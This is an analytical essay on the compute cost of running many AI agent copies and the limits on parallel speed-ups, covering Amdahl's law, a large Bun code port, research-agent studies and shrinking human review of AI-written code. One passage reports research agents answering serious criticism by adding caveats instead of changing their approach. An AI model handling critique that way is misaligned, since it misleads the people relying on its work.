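With the table's assumptions up to the speed correction, thirty thousand agents would need about 2,400 H100-equivalents in the high case, 75,000 in the middle case and 200,000 in the low case. Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has added many since, so the agents may have used anywhere from well under 1% to more than a tenth of its chips.

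The number of agents also may not equal the number of working copies, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish and may start several copies to work on parts of its task. The 30,000 figure excludes Anthropic's customers and any other internal systems. Staff decide how many agents to start based on how much useful work they have and how many results they can check, so the figure could be far below what the hardware allows.

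The number of weekly users is an even worse guide to the number of copies. If each of the 1.2 billion users receives ten answers of 500 tokens a week, the total is about 10 million tokens per second. At 84 tokens per second each, 120,000 copies could write that, or one for every 10,000 users. But if just 1% of users each generated a million tokens a day, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Meta's employees, they would need another 1.7 million copies, so a company could lose users and still need many more chips.

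Token counts are a better measure of demand. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, which Epoch AI converts to about 130 million output tokens per second, assuming eight input tokens for each output token. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could easily produce that with short inputs. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could supply only 500 million, so a fleet with plenty of capacity for chat can still have too little for agents.

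### What limits growth

Dean expected production to be limited at first by high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, and by advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Processors were less of a constraint because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors. Packaging and memory output could each double every year, but newer chips are harder to make, so he thought production would grow only 1.65-fold a year. After 2027 he expected processor production to limit growth to 1.25-fold a year.

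The first part of this has held up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory had been the bottlenecks in 2025. By May, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A memory shortage limits long-context agents most, since their caches need more memory.

Power takes longer to add than chips do. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its 2024 study of the limits on training, Epoch AI noted that the most recent power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build, and it expected new gas or solar supply to take three to five years. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it would have 2.4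 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and more efficient chips would raise that further.

Money may run short before either. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it consumed most of the operating profits of the companies building the data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. If the two start with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, fourfold annual growth would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

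Capacity can grow faster than the number of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing even faster. By Epoch AI's rough measures, Google and the industry as a whole were each processing about ten times more tokens every year, although many of those tokens come from small models that need little hardware.

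### What a copy costs when chips are scarce

Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running the copy uses chips that could do something else. Running it costs little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise be idle, or whatever someone else would have paid for them if that person is waiting to use them.

The table applies this to a copy from DeepSeek's service, which uses 1/51 of a chip, and to a fast, long-context copy from the middle case above, which uses about 2.5 chips.

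| Alternative use of the chip | Per chip-hour | DeepSeek copy, per hour | Long-context copy, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (electricity only) | $0.13 | 0.3 cents | $0.33 |
| Rent to another company | $2.00 | 4 cents | $5.00 |
| The same after a 30% rise in rents | $2.60 | 5 cents | $6.50 |
| Serve customers at R1's list prices | $12.90 | 25 cents | $32 |

The 30% is Epoch AI's estimate of how much the price of a chip-hour rose in the first months of 2026. The last row is DeepSeek's theoretical revenue for the day divided by its chip-hours. It applies only if customers would have bought those tokens at full price. For a company that turns paying customers away, an internal copy can cost about six times the rent of the chips it uses, or a hundred times the cost of their electricity.

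SpaceX has already had to choose between renting out its chips and running its own models on them. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Even if the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour. Running its own models there would have been the better choice only if each copy was worth more than the rent on the chips it used.

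Research involves a similar tradeoff, even though no money changes hands. When a company moves a chip from experiments to running another AI researcher, it gives up the result of an experiment that chip could have run. Dean's 6% is the point where he thought one more copy would no longer be worth that loss. With more chips for experiments, the company could also make good use of more copies.

The cost of running another copy can change within a day. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Processing a batch of documents that can wait until night may cost little more than the electricity, but at midday the same batch uses chips that another customer would pay full price for.

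## Putting many copies on one project

A thousand copies do about a thousand times as much work as one copy when they work on separate tasks, but usually less than that on a single project, because some steps can't be divided and dividing the rest creates extra work.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and copies can take over 80 of them. If the copies do their part 20 times faster, it takes 4 hours. The other 20 hours don't change, so the job takes 24 hours and runs about 4.2 times faster overall. If *f* is the share of the original time that the copies speed up, and *s* is how many times faster they do that part, the new time is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the old one. Therefore:

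**speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)**

This is Amdahl's law. Sotala's version replaces *s* with the number of processors, which assumes that *n* processors do their share of the work exactly *n* times faster than one would.

| Share of the job that copies speed up | That share runs 20 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
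| 80% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |

If the copies do 80% of a job 20 times faster, the overall speed-up is 4.2. Making them 1,000 times faster on that share raises it only to 5, while having them do 95% of the job at 20 times the speed raises it to 10.3.

The law applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If 20 copies each work for the full 80 hours, they do 1,600 hours of work, and the project as a whole gets 16.2 times as much work done as before. This figure holds only if the 20 hours of planning and checking don't grow with the project.

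### Workers raised to a power

Economists often describe diminishing returns with a different formula, in which output grows as the number of workers raised to a power *p* between 0 and 1:

| Power *p* | Output with twice as many workers | Output with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 178 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 501 times |

This formula has no upper limit, but each additional worker adds less than the one before. In research, one reason is that people working at the same time often pursue the same idea.

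The value of *p* for research is poorly known. As the number of researchers grew, their tools improved and the remaining problems became harder, so the effect of numbers alone is difficult to isolate. Forecasts mostly assume a value, and for a thousand copies the choice between 0.5 and 0.9 changes the answer 16-fold. A value measured on people might not apply to copies, which can read one another's notes in seconds but are more likely to have the same ideas.

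### A project that divided well

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project unusually well suited to many copies. Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and after 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

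The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices. Three engineers would cost $720,000 for a year, at 2,000 hours each and the $120 an hour assumed earlier. The year is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Anthropic also reports that individual developers there moved ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages in a month.

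The work was easy to divide because copies could translate Bun's 1,448 files separately. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for the other copies. He then tried the method on three files. Later the compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors. The workflow grouped these by package and divided them among 64 copies.

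It was also easy to check. The old program defined what the new one had to do, so nobody had to decide on features. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a language the port didn't affect, so they still worked. On one platform, 60,624 tests made 1.39 million checks. Few projects start with such a complete description of the right answer. For each copy writing code, at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. Another copy then applied the corrections.

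Even here, the copies spent much of their time not writing. They produced 690 million output tokens in 11 days, or about 730 per second. Nine copies writing continuously at 80 tokens per second each could have produced about as much. Presumably the copies spent the rest of the time reading or waiting for other programs, and sometimes fewer than 64 were running.

### Coordination and duplicated effort

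About two minutes into the first full run, the copies began interfering with each other. One set aside the unsaved changes in their shared folder, another restored them, and then a later command discarded them. Giving every copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the copies among four folders and banned the commands that had caused the problem. The copies still shared one machine, where a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

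Coordination can become much harder as a team grows, because *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A team of 64 copies has 2,016 pairs, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Sumner's copies mostly didn't need to talk to one another because they followed the same written rules and worked from a common list.

Even a small cost per copy can eventually outweigh the gain. Suppose that 80% of a job divides perfectly, but each copy adds 0.05% of the original time in coordination:

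**time = 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ *n* + 0.0005 × *n***

The job runs fastest with 40 copies, at 4.2 times its original speed. With 1,000 copies, it runs at only 1.4 times its original speed.

Duplicated effort wastes copies even when they don't interfere with one another. If 100 copies each pick one of 100 equally attractive ideas at random, they will try about 63 different ideas on average. Copies of one model will probably try fewer, since they have similar preferences as well as similar errors. Even 1,000 copies can't try more than the 100 ideas available. Assigning ideas centrally and keeping a shared record of failed attempts prevents much of this waste, but a person or system has to maintain the assignments and the record.

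### Steps that must wait for one another

At their fastest, Sumner's copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the million lines they added would take 13 hours, about 5% of the 11 days, so writing the code instantly would have saved less than a day. The copies had to fix the compiler errors before the program could start, and it had to start before they could run the tests.

Publishing the new version took longer than the port itself. Sumner merged the port into the main project on 14 May, and on 19 July Willison (2026) noted that it was still available only as a test version. Those 66 days bring the total to at least 77. If a port by hand took a year and then needed the same 66 days, using copies made the whole project 5.6 times faster, compared with 33 times for the port alone. The team also used some of the 66 days to make other improvements, and Anthropic's Claude Code had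 been using the new version since June.

Extra copies do little to speed up a chain of dependent steps, but faster copies help, which is a reason to pay for a fast mode. A team can also agree in advance how the parts of a system will fit together, so work on all of them can start at once. Spare copies can guess the result of the current step, start the next one based on that guess, and discard the work if the guess was wrong.

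### Experiments that need chips or time

Researchers often have to wait for an experiment's results before they know what to do next. In one test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran an experiment that occupied three chips for nine hours. If 1,000 copies each had to run such an experiment on a stock of 300 chips, 100 could run at a time and the last would finish after 90 hours. Another thousand copies would only lengthen the queue. This is why Dean's forecast assigned far more chips to experiments than to running the AI researchers.

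Adding copies also cannot shorten a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. Simulations can replace some physical experiments, and a laboratory with enough equipment can run several experiments at once. Choosing better experiments helps whether they run on chips or laboratory equipment, because the same hardware then produces more useful results.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weakest at making good choices. Each agent was given the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and a separate budget for chips. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People extended the deadline, fixed a fault in the agents' software and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering.

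The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments and choice of methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours based on tests too small to be conclusive. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent, so a bigger budget alone wouldn't have helped.

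Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way when tried on one of the questions. Still, the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Stronger models have since come out. The results support the claim that engineering and research judgment are separate abilities more strongly than the claim that agents will continue to lack research judgment.

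### Human review

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code that developers write with AI becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, are:

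| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more code is a very poor substitute for that effort. If both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, an assumption made here for illustration, the standard formula is:

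**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This estimate for software is even more pessimistic than Amdahl's law, which is the same kind of formula with an elasticity of 0.5. With equal weights, Amdahl's law would let unlimited code double output.

Counting releases may understate the gain because each release can contain more than before, and the study leaves out software that companies build for internal use. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose overall, while total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

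*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper's main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it removes the effect of changes that affected the whole company.

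The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and took about nine months to reach twofold. Over a similar period, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If spending alone had caused the increase, output would have grown in proportion to spending to the power of 0.18. This exponent is rough because the tools and the developers' skill with them also changed.

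The total number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Changes the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other changes of similar size.

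The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because agents got simpler tasks. He et al.'s comparison handles that problem better. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

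Teams can save reviewers' time by having tests catch routine errors and by deciding in advance which changes are safe enough to merge without a person reading them. They can also train more reviewers, but that takes far longer than starting more copies.

### Whether better models will remove the need for human review

If models make fewer mistakes and catch more of their own, people could check samples instead of every change. Sumner did something like this with Bun. He read a lot of the code but couldn't read a million lines, so he mainly checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences from the old version. The reviewers found serious memory errors in code that looked correct and had compiled. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to the new version.

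Data from He and colleagues give this view some support. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise as human review became less common. That rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but not security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The Bun result depended on more than a million automatic checks. Without such checks, a company would have to trust AI reviewers that may make the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

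A reliable AI reviewer would make large numbers of copies much more useful, because a project could generate a hundred drafts and keep the best. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers built on the agents' own model never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later did. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents also tended to answer serious criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

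Some developers have already reduced human review without waiting for better evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use. For developers running fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The decline doesn't show that review has become unnecessary, because reviewers with too much to read would also review a smaller share.

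Human review will probably disappear first from routine changes with strong tests, and last from work where people disagree about what counts as a good result. Once review is gone, the other work people still do would limit the speedup. Suppose the 20 unchanged hours in the opening example consist of ten hours of review and ten of deciding what to build. If copies also did the review 20 times faster, the whole job would run 6.9 times faster instead of 4.2, and the ten hours of decisions would make up more than two-thirds of the new total.
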